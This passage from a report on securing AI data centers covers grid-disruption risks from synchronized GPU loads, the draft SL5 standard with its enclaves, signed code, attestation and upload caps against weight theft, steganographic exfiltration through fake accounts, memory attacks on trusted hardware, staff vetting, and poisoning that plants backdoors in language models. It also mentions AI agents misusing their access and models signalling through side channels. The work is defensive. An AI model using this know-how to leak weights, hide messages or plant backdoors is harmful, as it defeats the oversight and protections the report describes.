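Spare equipment helps less against digital attack than against ordinary breakdowns, because a single intrusion can disable two chillers at once if they run the same firmware. WilmerHale therefore tells operators to look for suppliers, software and control paths that their redundant systems share. Using two suppliers makes an attack more work, but the operator then has two sets of software to maintain.

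### Checking imported power equipment

An attacker may not need to break in if equipment arrives with a backdoor. In August 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14421 to reduce this risk in the US grid. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) prohibits certain purchases, imports and installations of foreign-produced equipment, but only where the Energy Secretary has made the required findings. According to Fox Business' *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment*, the Energy Department has 120 days, until late December, to publish rules, and can draw up a list of approved equipment and vendors.

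The order covers transmission systems of 69 kilovolts or more. SecurityWeek lists transformers, inverters, batteries, industrial controllers and their firmware among the targeted technologies. (An inverter converts direct current from solar panels or batteries to the grid's alternating current.) Pillsbury, a law firm, says the department may also require owners to monitor, isolate or remove equipment already installed. Local distribution equipment is exempt. The order could therefore apply to a large site's main transformers but not its pumps and chillers, which an intruder could also use to shut the site down.

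For those, the operator has to do its own checking. WilmerHale recommends finding out where the equipment and its firmware come from, who can update it and who ultimately owns the supplier. Contracts should require authenticated updates and a list of components. Knowing the country of origin is useful, but a trusted supplier can still ship vulnerable software. Long back orders and reliance on Chinese factories leave developers with few alternatives. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, expects the order to create significant uncertainty for developers trying to build quickly. It is too early to say whether the order will make sites safer.

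### Tenants who make the power swing

AI training draws power unevenly because the chips alternate between computing and waiting for data. When many jobs run at different rhythms, their peaks and dips largely cancel out, but when the jobs are synchronized, the whole site's demand rises and falls with them. Two studies from 2026 examine what happens if a tenant synchronizes jobs deliberately.

In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) used programs that switched a GPU between high and low power up to thousands of times a second. An ordinary customer could run them without special privileges. The main results come from a simulated 1-megawatt local grid in which GPUs made up about a quarter of the load and solar panels and similar sources supplied up to 90 percent of the power. With 1,000 GPUs in perfect synchrony, distortion of the electric current reached 46.8 percent, against a recommended limit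 of 13 percent. The system also became unstable, so oscillations grew instead of dying away.

The hardware test was much smaller, with six GPUs on an 8-kilowatt test grid. The power supplies inside the computers absorbed much of the fast signal. Some of the disturbance reached the UPS, where the ripple in its internal voltage rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent, above the suggested limit. This increase is evidence of electrical stress, but it doesn't show that an attack could cause a blackout. The paper also simulates the collapse of 81 percent of the load on a model of the European grid, but it starts from a disturbance equal to 2 percent of all demand, which for Europe would be several gigawatts. The six-GPU test provides very little evidence about whether a tenant could cause a disturbance that large.

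The swings in *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are much slower, at around one per second. Alexakis and colleagues argue that a site's power electronics largely absorb signals as fast as those in *Bit2Watt*, while slower ones pass through and can disturb large generators. Ji and colleagues' measurements partly support this, although they found that the UPS turned some of the fast signal into slower distortion. For a large site on a strong grid, the slower swings seem the more serious concern.

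Alexakis and colleagues first measured how closely one GPU could follow a timed pattern. With the institution's permission, they then coordinated several CPU nodes on one of the world's 20 largest supercomputers. A laboratory about a kilometer away on the same substation recorded a 0.2-volt swing. The effect was tiny, but it showed that timed computing work can be detected outside the building.

In the main experiment, the researchers connected 20 processor nodes to a simulated grid based on public information about Saudi Arabia's. The nodes drew about 9 kilowatts at their peak. To represent a 1-gigawatt site, the researchers multiplied the measured power by more than 100,000 and assumed that the attacker controlled every machine. The scaled demand alternated between about 0.82 and 1.1 gigawatts, with brief spikes beyond that range. Based on the rack figures given earlier, a real site of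 this size would hold around half a million accelerators. A tenant who rented close to that many would be hard to overlook, but an attacker could conceal a smaller share by using several false accounts.

Power demand can also swing without an attacker. In the same paper's model of a shared data center, three unrelated training jobs that used 40 percent of the power made total demand swing by 29 percent of its average. A developer that runs only its own models has no outside tenants to worry about, but its demand may naturally swing more. It also has to consider a stolen account or an insider who can schedule jobs.

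An attacker could combine the two routes. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a data center with its own solar supply. Neither altered inverter settings nor a flood of AI requests destabilized it alone, but both together at a vulnerable moment did. If the simulation is right, locking down the inverter settings would stop the combined attack even if the operator couldn't identify the malicious requests.

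### What happened when 1.5 gigawatts dropped off

The closest real-world evidence of the scale at stake is an accident in Northern Virginia. On July 10, 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed, and the line's automatic attempts to reconnect caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 60 data centers switched to backup power, and the grid lost around 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*.

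Data centers can drop off the grid suddenly without being attacked. In one incident, many sites were set to switch to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and stay there until someone reconnected them manually. NERC found that about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. Losing demand suddenly leaves too much generation on the grid, which raises frequency and voltage. Operators had to bring the voltage back down, but neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level.

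A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a conductor on another Virginia line pulled loose. The preliminary explanation is badly tightened bolts. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power. Some sites disconnected because of the original fault, which left the voltage high enough that others disconnected too. The grid operator PJM again reported no significant effect on reliability. These events show that identical settings can make many sites act as one very large load, and an intruder who could change such settings at many sites might cause a similar drop in demand on purpose. They don't show that a tenant could bring down the grid, and a single drop differs from a swing that repeats every second.

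### Keeping the load steady

Alexakis and colleagues tested software that compares each job's power use with the site's total, identifies the jobs that contribute most to the swing, and lengthens some of their pauses so that the peaks no longer coincide. In the 20-node experiment, it reduced the average (root-mean-square) swing in the scaled-up demand from 199 to 31 megawatts. In a separate simulation, two data centers using it kept 96.8 percent of their computing throughput. This is the best-tested defense here against slow swings, but it has not yet been tested on half a million accelerators. It also can't distinguish sabotage from a customer's inefficient code, though that hardly matters if the operator only wants to stop the swing.

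The operator first needs better sensors to detect the faster signals. Ji and colleagues found that routine monitoring averages away most of the evidence of their attack, because the rack meter they examined took only one reading per second. Dedicated electrical sensors detected the attack much more reliably.

Batteries can smooth swings in the load whatever their cause. To cancel a swing of 200 megawatts above and below the average once a second, they would have to supply 200 megawatts for half a second, then absorb 200 megawatts for the next half second. That is only about 28 kilowatt-hours each way, less than many electric cars store. But handling so much power and reversing direction so often is difficult and wears out ordinary batteries. Supercapacitors store less energy but tolerate rapid cycling, so they may be better suited. Ji and colleagues propose both but tested neither against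 their attack. The supercomputer in the other study reportedly had batteries and flywheels, which may partly explain the small voltage swing, but the trial didn't measure their contribution. Large batteries also add another controller for an intruder to attack.

Some grid operators already limit how fast demand may change. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives limits of 10 megawatts per minute for the operator in Alberta, Canada, and 60 in Denmark. At those rates, a 1-gigawatt site would take 100 minutes to go from zero to full power in Alberta and about 17 minutes in Denmark. Neither workload study tested these limits as a defense. A limit also has to apply over short intervals, because a meter that averages over a minute would miss a swing that repeats every second. The site would still need batteries or scheduling software to comply.

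PJM also wants data centers to stay connected through brief voltage dips, which would address the cause of the Virginia events. US regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first standards for large computing loads by December 31, 2026, but these won't set minimum requirements for staying connected. NERC expects to add those in 2027. Until then, whether data centers stay connected depends largely on settings that each operator chose to protect its own equipment, often without knowing what its neighbors had chosen.

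## How can the chips, their software and their network be protected from tampering?

Someone who can change the software on an accelerator can copy the model, corrupt its results or stop it from running. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues contains a detailed design for preventing this. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and new chip features, because operators can't add those quickly. About 100 people did the technical work, including engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data center providers. The design has no test results, since nobody seems to have built the whole thing. In 2025, Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could make full use of a leading model while defending it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.

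### An isolated network with a stricter one inside

The outer layer is an air-gapped network for developing, training and running models within the company. It can't serve outside customers, which would rule out a chatbot business, but the standard is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company's best model may be worth more used internally than sold. The network can span several sites, including researchers' offices, if every site follows the same rules and encrypted lines connect them. Data from outside must wait in a physically separate staging area until software, and sometimes a person, has screened it.

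The weight enclave is inside this network and holds the machines that train, run, fine-tune or examine the protected model, and as little else as possible. Nobody may write and run code interactively there. A researcher could test a new idea on a lower-risk model in the outer network, where confined machines may run unreviewed code, and then submit the finished program for testing and signing. AI models that write and run their own experiments also have to do so outside the enclave. The strict review then applies only to software that can access the weights. How much this would slow research probably depends on how often people need the full model to test an idea.

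To sign a program, the operator computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a private key. Before running the program, the accelerator recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one bit, the check fails. The standard applies this check to the accelerator's firmware, using keys that the manufacturer builds into the chip, so the chip refuses unsigned firmware even if an intruder controls the host server. The standard also applies it to the small programs that make up a training job, each of which does something like multiply two matrices.

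An intruder who controls the host server could still leak the model by running approved operations in a harmful order. For example, copying a block of memory is harmless in one job but part of a theft in another. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and see two promising remedies. The firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Or the operator could merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together. The operator can do this without the chipmaker's help, but it may make the software more complicated. It is not yet clear whether either remedy is practical for everyday training.

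Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryptors made by different companies. The second encrypts the output of the first, so an attacker can't read the traffic by exploiting a flaw or backdoor in just one product. This follows the "Rule of Two" of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Each device must be validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Even encrypted traffic from an enclave may leave the secure area only through hardened conduit with alarms.

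Two devices in series are less reliable than one. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, the link works about 99.8 percent of the time, and its expected downtime doubles from about 9 to 17.5 hours a year. An encryptor that fails closed, stopping all traffic when something goes wrong, is the right choice against theft, but it means a saboteur can cut the link by disabling either device. A second pair in parallel would help, though the standard lists the design of such backups as an open question.

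### Capping the data that leaves

A thief who gets past all of this still has to send the weights out of the building, so hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how much data can leave each second. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early case for this in 2024, arguing that an upload limit is relatively simple to enforce and could work even when an attacker has completely taken over the servers.

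The minimum time for a theft is

t = S / R

where S is the size of the model and R the cap. A 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to leave. One terabyte is a reasonable size for the example, since MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts the weights of a leading model at hundreds of gigabytes or more.

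A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights. Thieves can compress them more than companies do to run models cheaply, because a stolen copy doesn't have to work immediately. If compression damages it, the thief can repair it later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this allows 16-fold to 100-fold compression.

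| Compression | Data to move | Time at 1 megabit per second | Cap needed to keep the theft at 93 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 1 megabit per second |
| 16-fold | 62.5 gigabytes | 5.8 days | 62.5 kilobits per second |
| 100-fold | 10 gigabytes | 22 hours | 10 kilobits per second |

The evidence is stronger for the middle row than for the last. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which is closer to 14-fold than 16-fold, then retrained it on about 0.01 percent as much text as its makers had used. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model with 7 billion parameters did much worse at 1.52 bits, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, though it got far less retraining. The 100-fold figure relies on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights changed little under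 extreme compression, but the researchers didn't fully test whether that model still worked. Leading models are much larger than any of these. A defender should probably still assume the last row, because a cap that is too loose fails without warning.

A cap this low leaves room for text. A token (a word or part of a word) takes about 17 bits without compression, so 1 megabit per second carries around 60,000 tokens per second. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used language models to compress chatbot text to about 9 percent of that size without losing information, which would allow about 11 times as many tokens. With that compression, an enclave could send out several thousand tokens per second at 10 kilobits per second. The standard also suggests deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending out only a plan for an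 experiment and letting a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out.

A public service is a different matter. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, which comes to 3 terabytes a day. A cap loose enough for that traffic would let a 1-terabyte model out in eight hours. The operator would surely notice if every customer received gibberish, so a careful thief would hide the weights inside normal-looking answers to fake accounts, a technique called steganography. In the paper's model, the theft takes

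T = M × c / (E × N × s)

days, where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits that each user receives per day, N the number of fake accounts and s the fraction of each answer that can hide stolen data. The paper assumes a model of about 3.6 terabytes, 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden fraction of 10 percent. If the service sends only text, the theft takes about 6,000 days, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, it takes 118 days, or less than four with compression. An operator can reduce this risk considerably by generating images and speech on separate servers, so that only text leaves the ones holding the main model.

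The operator can also check the model's answers for hidden data. A language model chooses each token by a known procedure, so a second computer can check whether the model would plausibly have given a particular answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes this check and derives limits on how much data a thief could still hide. It also points out that if a theft takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having by the end. A theft of 93 days is rather short by that measure. If the thief compressed the model 100-fold, the cap would have to be about 2.5 kilobits per second to make the theft last a year.

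Rinberg and colleagues suggest an even narrower channel for the most capable models. A small model outside the protected area writes the answers and asks the large model only yes-or-no questions, so each reply is a single bit. In their tests, ten replies helped the small model solve between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that it had failed but the large model could solve. Most of that gain came from asking the questions. On six of the eight test sets, the small model came within five percentage points of the same result when it answered its own questions. The large model was also given the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in real use. So this channel is very secure but, for now, carries little of the large model's value.

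The standard gives no number for the cap. Each operator has to set one based on the size of its model and the attacker it expects. According to the standard, the approach works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Companies are still some way from such limits. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes bandwidth controls already in use, which help reveal a theft through unusual traffic. Anthropic expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time". A cap also doesn't protect small secrets. At 1 megabit per second, ten pages describing a new training method would leave in a quarter of a second.

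Training spread over several sites would suffer most, because each enclave has to fit in one facility and no network may link two enclaves directly. Anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Training runs that now depend on fast links between sites would become impossible or need new methods. One idea, which Thiergart and colleagues call speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which a courier carries the updates between sites once a day. They would consider relaxing the rule if someone showed that long-distance encrypted links can withstand a state attacker.

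This conflicts with the advice to disperse computers. An operator can still run the finished model in enclaves at several sites, but a single training run would have to stay at one site, and a courier would have to carry its checkpoints off-site. If the courier leaves once a day, a successful attack could erase a day or more of training progress.

### How a chip proves what it has loaded

Signing code keeps unapproved software off a chip, but it doesn't give other computers evidence that the chip checked the signature. Attestation provides that evidence in several steps.

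1. During manufacturing, the chipmaker gives each chip a secret key, for example by setting tiny fuses in the silicon, and certifies the matching public key. The host server can't read the secret.
2. When the chip starts, a small piece of built-in code runs first. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and computes its hash, called a measurement.
3. Each piece of firmware does the same for the next one before handing over control. In a common arrangement, the chip combines the measurements into a single value, M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(code)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. Leaving out or reordering a piece changes the final value.
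4. The computer asking for evidence sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report with its identity, its measurements and that number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report.
5. The other computer checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions. Only then does it send the model or the key to decrypt it.

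Accelerators in an enclave have to check one another in this way before they exchange data, without relying on the host server. Because a report describes the software at start-up and an intruder may arrive afterward, the standard also calls for repeated attestation, with logs that reveal any later editing.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the protected virtual machines in AMD's server processors, explains that a valid attestation report shows which code the machine loaded, but not whether that code is correct. Approved firmware that contains a flaw will still pass attestation. The report also doesn't show whether the data is sound, whether the silicon computes correctly or, unless the software is designed to show it, what kind of work the chip is doing. The report can be trusted only while the signing key stays secret.

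### Gaps in the chips, and attacks on their memory

The standard calls for an accelerator that protects itself even if an intruder controls its host server. It would control which parts of its memory the host can read, encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators, and detect physical tampering, to which it might respond by erasing its secrets. Tamper protection has to cover the computing cores too, because they can only work on decrypted data.

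Current accelerators are not fully protected against tampering. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a trusted execution environment in the server's CPU for memory isolation and code checks, and that commercial security promises exclude physical attacks. No current product prevents composition attacks. Chipmakers have to add the missing protections before they finalize a design, so buyers have to request them years ahead. It is unclear whether suitable chips will exist in time for the task force's target of 2028 or 2029. Government agencies may already have some of the needed technology. Nevo wants US agencies to license their anti-tamper methods to chipmakers, although secrecy concerns have stopped them from sharing some of these methods before.

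Relying on the ordinary processor became more worrying in 2025, when researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat its protections. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains two of these attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which both use a small device placed between the memory modules and the main board. In TEE.fail, the attacker records encrypted data on its way to memory and works out secrets from patterns in it. Battering RAM exposes secrets by making two memory addresses lead to the same place. A third attack, WireTap, broke SGX, an Intel protection for servers, from a similar position.

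The patterns exist because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. An older version of SGX for consumer PCs resisted this kind of attack by adding a value that changed with every write. Restoring such a feature requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, so a software update can't fix the chips already in use.

According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the TEE.fail attack extracted the key that certifies attestation on Intel's TDX system. Someone who holds that key could presumably make an altered machine appear genuine. On AMD's SEV-SNP, TEE.fail bypassed a feature meant to hide the encrypted data.

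The chipmakers say these products don't promise to stop physical attacks. AMD did respond to an earlier attack, BadRAM, by adding a start-up check for memory addresses that lead to the same place, and its attestation reports now show whether the check ran. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that a cheap device has since evaded it. The *AMD SEV-SNP* primer treats the recent attacks as confirmation that physical access belongs outside the threat model. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards but not its software, but it gives little assurance to a foreign government that suspects the machine's owner, who can open the server and take as long as needed.

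A well-guarded building makes these attacks harder, because someone has to install the device by hand. *TEE Anchor* makes this point about large cloud companies. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes assuring customers that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data center, so that they can take its physical security into account.

The main attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* needs only software, so guards don't help against it. It exploits a flaw in how AMD's Milan processors decrypt their firmware, which lets an attacker run code on the built-in security processor and read the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. A machine whose secret has leaked could then pass as fully updated when it isn't. Milan dates from 2021, and the result doesn't show that newer chips have the same flaw, but operators need a way to quickly stop trusting a whole generation of chips,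 and enough other machines to keep working when they do.

### Rooms built like intelligence facilities

The rooms around the machines follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for places where officials handle intelligence secrets. The standard divides a facility into red zones, which can contain protected information, and black zones, which have no network path to it. Every computer on the SL5 network has to be in a red zone, including a researcher's terminal in a city office.

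The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone form an unbroken shell that also blocks sound. The shell has no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small space with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Sensors cover the entrances and the interior, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 if it is in approved containers. Those response times come from rules about protecting documents. A saboteur can do a lot of damage to a row of servers in five minutes, so an operator worried about sabotage would probably want guards closer.

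A shielded room protects against side channels, in particular radio emissions, and special power equipment prevents anyone from reading the signals off the electricity supply. The standard mentions that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages through side channels on purpose. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones aren't allowed.

Racks that handle the protected weights also need their own shielded cabinets, which have to weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. This is difficult for an AI rack because thick power cables and coolant pipes have to pass through the shield without letting signals out. The standard leaves open whether the full 100 decibels is necessary when the room is already shielded. Under the standard, builders should include as much of the shielding as they can in the original construction, so an existing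 data center would be hard to convert.

Two other open questions matter more for sabotage. The first is how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression between secure areas that share them. Even perfect protection around the servers is of limited use if they all depend on one pump room outside it. The second is who should approve the room. Government agencies inspect their own facilities, but under the draft a company's security chief would certify the company's site. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure how much assurance that gives, and an allied government might reasonably find it insufficient.

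### Checking equipment before it is installed

An attacker who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every other protection in it. The standard therefore requires checks from design to delivery. The operator keeps a list of its suppliers ranked by how much damage each could do, assesses them continuously, and writes its security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors. It buys from approved manufacturers to avoid counterfeits and, where possible, from more than one. For custom parts, it keeps the source code and the tools needed to rebuild them, in case a supplier goes out of business or is found to be compromised.

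When accelerators arrive, the operator tests a sample by trying to read protected memory from the host server, load unsigned firmware and obtain a valid attestation report. Inspectors can also X-ray critical parts, analyze their materials and measure their electrical behavior, before first use and periodically afterward. For ordinary servers, the draft mostly refers to existing US government rules on start-up checks.

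Sampling finds widespread tampering much more easily than a few altered chips. If a fraction f of a delivery is bad, the chance that a random sample of n chips contains at least one bad one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose the operator tests 500 chips chosen at random from 100,000. If an attacker altered 1 percent of the 100,000, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is over 99 percent. If the attacker altered only ten, it is about 5 percent. Both figures assume that the test recognizes an altered chip, which is doubtful for a hidden circuit that stays inactive until it receives a signal. Because an altered chip could pass every test, there is also good reason to control who handles the chips. Nevo wants the US Commerce Department to map the supply chain down to individual components, including shipping routes where someone could tamper with a delivery.

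Some of the best options require government involvement. The Trusted Foundry program, which vets chip factories, is open only to companies working on government contracts, as are the NSA's strongest certified encryptors. Nevo suggests that the government first build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, to find problems before anyone spends tens of billions of dollars on a full-sized facility. The pilot sites could also house a model that is found after training to need stronger protection.

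### Which of these measures stop sabotage?

Most of the design started from the problem of stolen weights, and some of it has no effect on a saboteur.

| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Removes the easiest way out | Removes the easiest way in, but also delays outside help |
| Signed code | Blocks unapproved copying programs | Blocks altered firmware and destructive programs |
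| Two encryptors | Keep traffic unreadable if one fails | Reveal altered data, but either one can stop the link |
| Bandwidth cap | Limits how fast weights can leave | None, and a saboteur could clog the narrow link |
| Attestation | Keeps weights away from altered machines | Reveals changed firmware, but not faulty hardware |
| Radio shielding | Stops leaks through emissions | Almost none |
| Secure rooms and alarms | Keep strangers away from the chips | Protect the servers, but not the chillers outside |
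| Supply-chain checks | Find some backdoors | Find some backdoors and some defective parts |

An operator worried mostly about sabotage should probably spend first on signed firmware, secure rooms and supply-chain checks. Shielded cabinets could wait, although the room itself has to be built correctly from the start. A developer protecting the only copy of a very dangerous model might put shielded cabinets first.

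Signing and the air gap can slow recovery after an attack. Engineers can't download replacements for damaged firmware, and any repair they write has to go through review. They can prepare by storing signed copies of working versions inside the enclave and practicing the recovery. But old versions may contain known flaws, so the operator also has to decide which ones the chips should still accept.

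The private signing key is a more serious weakness. A saboteur who obtained it could make destructive code look approved, and every accelerator would run that code and produce a valid attestation for it. The operator can keep the key in special hardware and require two people to approve each use. The system's safety then depends on whether those two people are honest and notice what they are signing.

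## How can sabotage from the inside be prevented and noticed?

Code signing, guarded rooms and air gaps let approved people, data and programs through, so a saboteur can get past them by gaining approval. A foreign agency might bribe or blackmail an employee or contractor. Corrupted training data or code might pass the checks. An AI agent, a model that runs commands and edits files by itself, might misuse the access it needs for its work. Vetting staff addresses only part of the problem, because loyal staff may still let in bad data or start a compromised agent.

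### Why quiet damage can cost more than an outage

In an outage, the developer loses the time that the machines stand idle, plus any work since the last checkpoint. Corruption can ruin all the work done since it began, because each training step adjusts the weights that the previous step produced. Suppose a run should take 100 days. If a saboteur cuts the power for a week, the developer loses about seven days. If the saboteur instead starts altering results on day 30 and nobody notices until day 70, the developer loses about 40 days.

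There is some evidence that small errors can do lasting damage without attracting attention. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits while training two very small models, with 124 and 135 million parameters. Engineers normally monitor training by following the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Errors in most of the forward calculation raised the loss sharply, but later training gradually repaired the damage. Errors in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers that determine which earlier words the model pays attention to, barely changed the loss at first but left it furthest from normal at the end.

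The experiment shows that a normal-looking loss curve is weak evidence that nobody has interfered. But the researchers measured the damage against the tiny differences between clean runs, so we can't conclude that such errors would ruin a leading model.

### Vetting staff and limiting what one person can do

The best-known infiltrations of technology companies involved theft or fraud, not sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get IT jobs at American companies. Commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, so they would miss an applicant's crippling debts or contact in a foreign intelligence service.

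The draft SL5 standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. (These levels rank jobs, whereas SL1 to SL5 rank the protection of a whole system.)

| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
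| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and with references | Also accept two-person approval and give notice of travel |
| SenL-5, for people entrusted with the weights | The same interviews, plus intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also follow special handling rules and accept restrictions after leaving |

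The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, which applicants for US security clearances fill in. The interviews at the top two levels are meant to assess character and reliability, which a records search can't do well. Employers repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. They also repeat it when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern. But if a foreign agency recruits an employee just after a screening, more than a year could pass before the next one, so the operator also has to limit what any one person can do.

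Thiergart and colleagues require two people, at least one of them at SenL-5, to approve important operations on protected models or their encryption keys. The operator can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither half works alone. If a foreign agency controls one in 100 of the eligible staff and the operator pairs people at random, the chance that both work for the agency is about one in 10,000. If the pairs never change, the agency can concentrate on two people who always work together. The NIST guidance that the standard builds on therefore suggests rotating these duties.

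Separation of duties applies the same idea to longer tasks. The engineer who writes a training program shouldn't also sign it, and an administrator shouldn't be able to edit the log of their own actions. Banks and other careful organizations routinely do this, and it costs little if the company is large enough to have different people for each job.

The rules for physical access are more demanding. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a red zone without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, suppliers' technicians and presumably visiting inspectors, must stay with a SenL-5 escort, and the operator logs what they do. Two authorized people must also be present at all times, which takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. A site with several red zones would need a team for each, and a shortage of escorts could delay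 urgent repairs.

Two-person approval can be dangerous in an emergency. If a coolant pipe bursts, a technician has to be able to shut the equipment down without first finding a colleague. The operator could let one person stop a machine but require two to restart it or override a safety limit. A dishonest technician could still cause an outage, but that is usually the easier kind of sabotage to notice and recover from.

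The levels also need some adjustment for sabotage. They take security-critical infrastructure into account in the draft, but the highest level is for people who handle model weights. An operator worried about sabotage should rank a chiller technician's job by how much damage someone in that job could do.

### What a private employer can't check

Government investigators can look much further into someone's life than an employer usually can. According to Gekker and colleagues, a clearance investigation covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, social media and patterns of mental health treatment, and it may include a polygraph test. False statements can lead to legal penalties as well as dismissal. The SL5 form collects similar information, but the employer can check the answers only against sources a private company may lawfully use.

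The law may restrict monitoring too. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks whether the planned monitoring is feasible in California, given its laws on privacy and background reports, and in Illinois, which restricts the use of biometric data such as fingerprints. The question is particularly important in California because several leading AI companies have their headquarters there.

The task force also hasn't decided what would count as equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens or who work in foreign offices. An American employer may be unable to get reliable records from another country, and a hostile government could supply false ones. Excluding all foreign citizens would be crude, since the company would lose good researchers and still be exposed to citizens who take bribes. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive rules can slow research, put off talented people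 and make too much depend on a few employees.

RAND explains that an applicant for a US security clearance needs a government agency as sponsor and official duties that require classified information, so a company can't simply buy clearances for its staff. A researcher training a commercial model may have neither. Gekker and colleagues write that the government could extend the clearance process to sensitive AI jobs, or carry out selected checks, such as looking for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

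The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* likewise sets out two paths. A formal partnership with the government would use its powers of investigation and give the strongest assurance, but it may need new legislation. Companies can instead use the five sensitivity levels without waiting for the government. The task force leaves open whether that is enough. It probably isn't enough for the few people with the most access if the attacker is a state that can spend $1 billion on one operation, but it should still hinder criminals and less determined states.

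### Poisoned training data

A developer collects far more text than its staff could read, much of it from public websites that anyone can edit. A saboteur can therefore plant documents on the web and wait for the developer to download them. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, so the model passes tests that don't include the trigger.

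Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

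Models of every size trained on 250 poisoned documents learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which barely weakened the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in several smaller experiments. One taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. Another poisoned a model's fine-tuning data so that the model would answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

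Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only simple behaviors and didn't test whether the backdoors from initial training survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than leading ones, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data.

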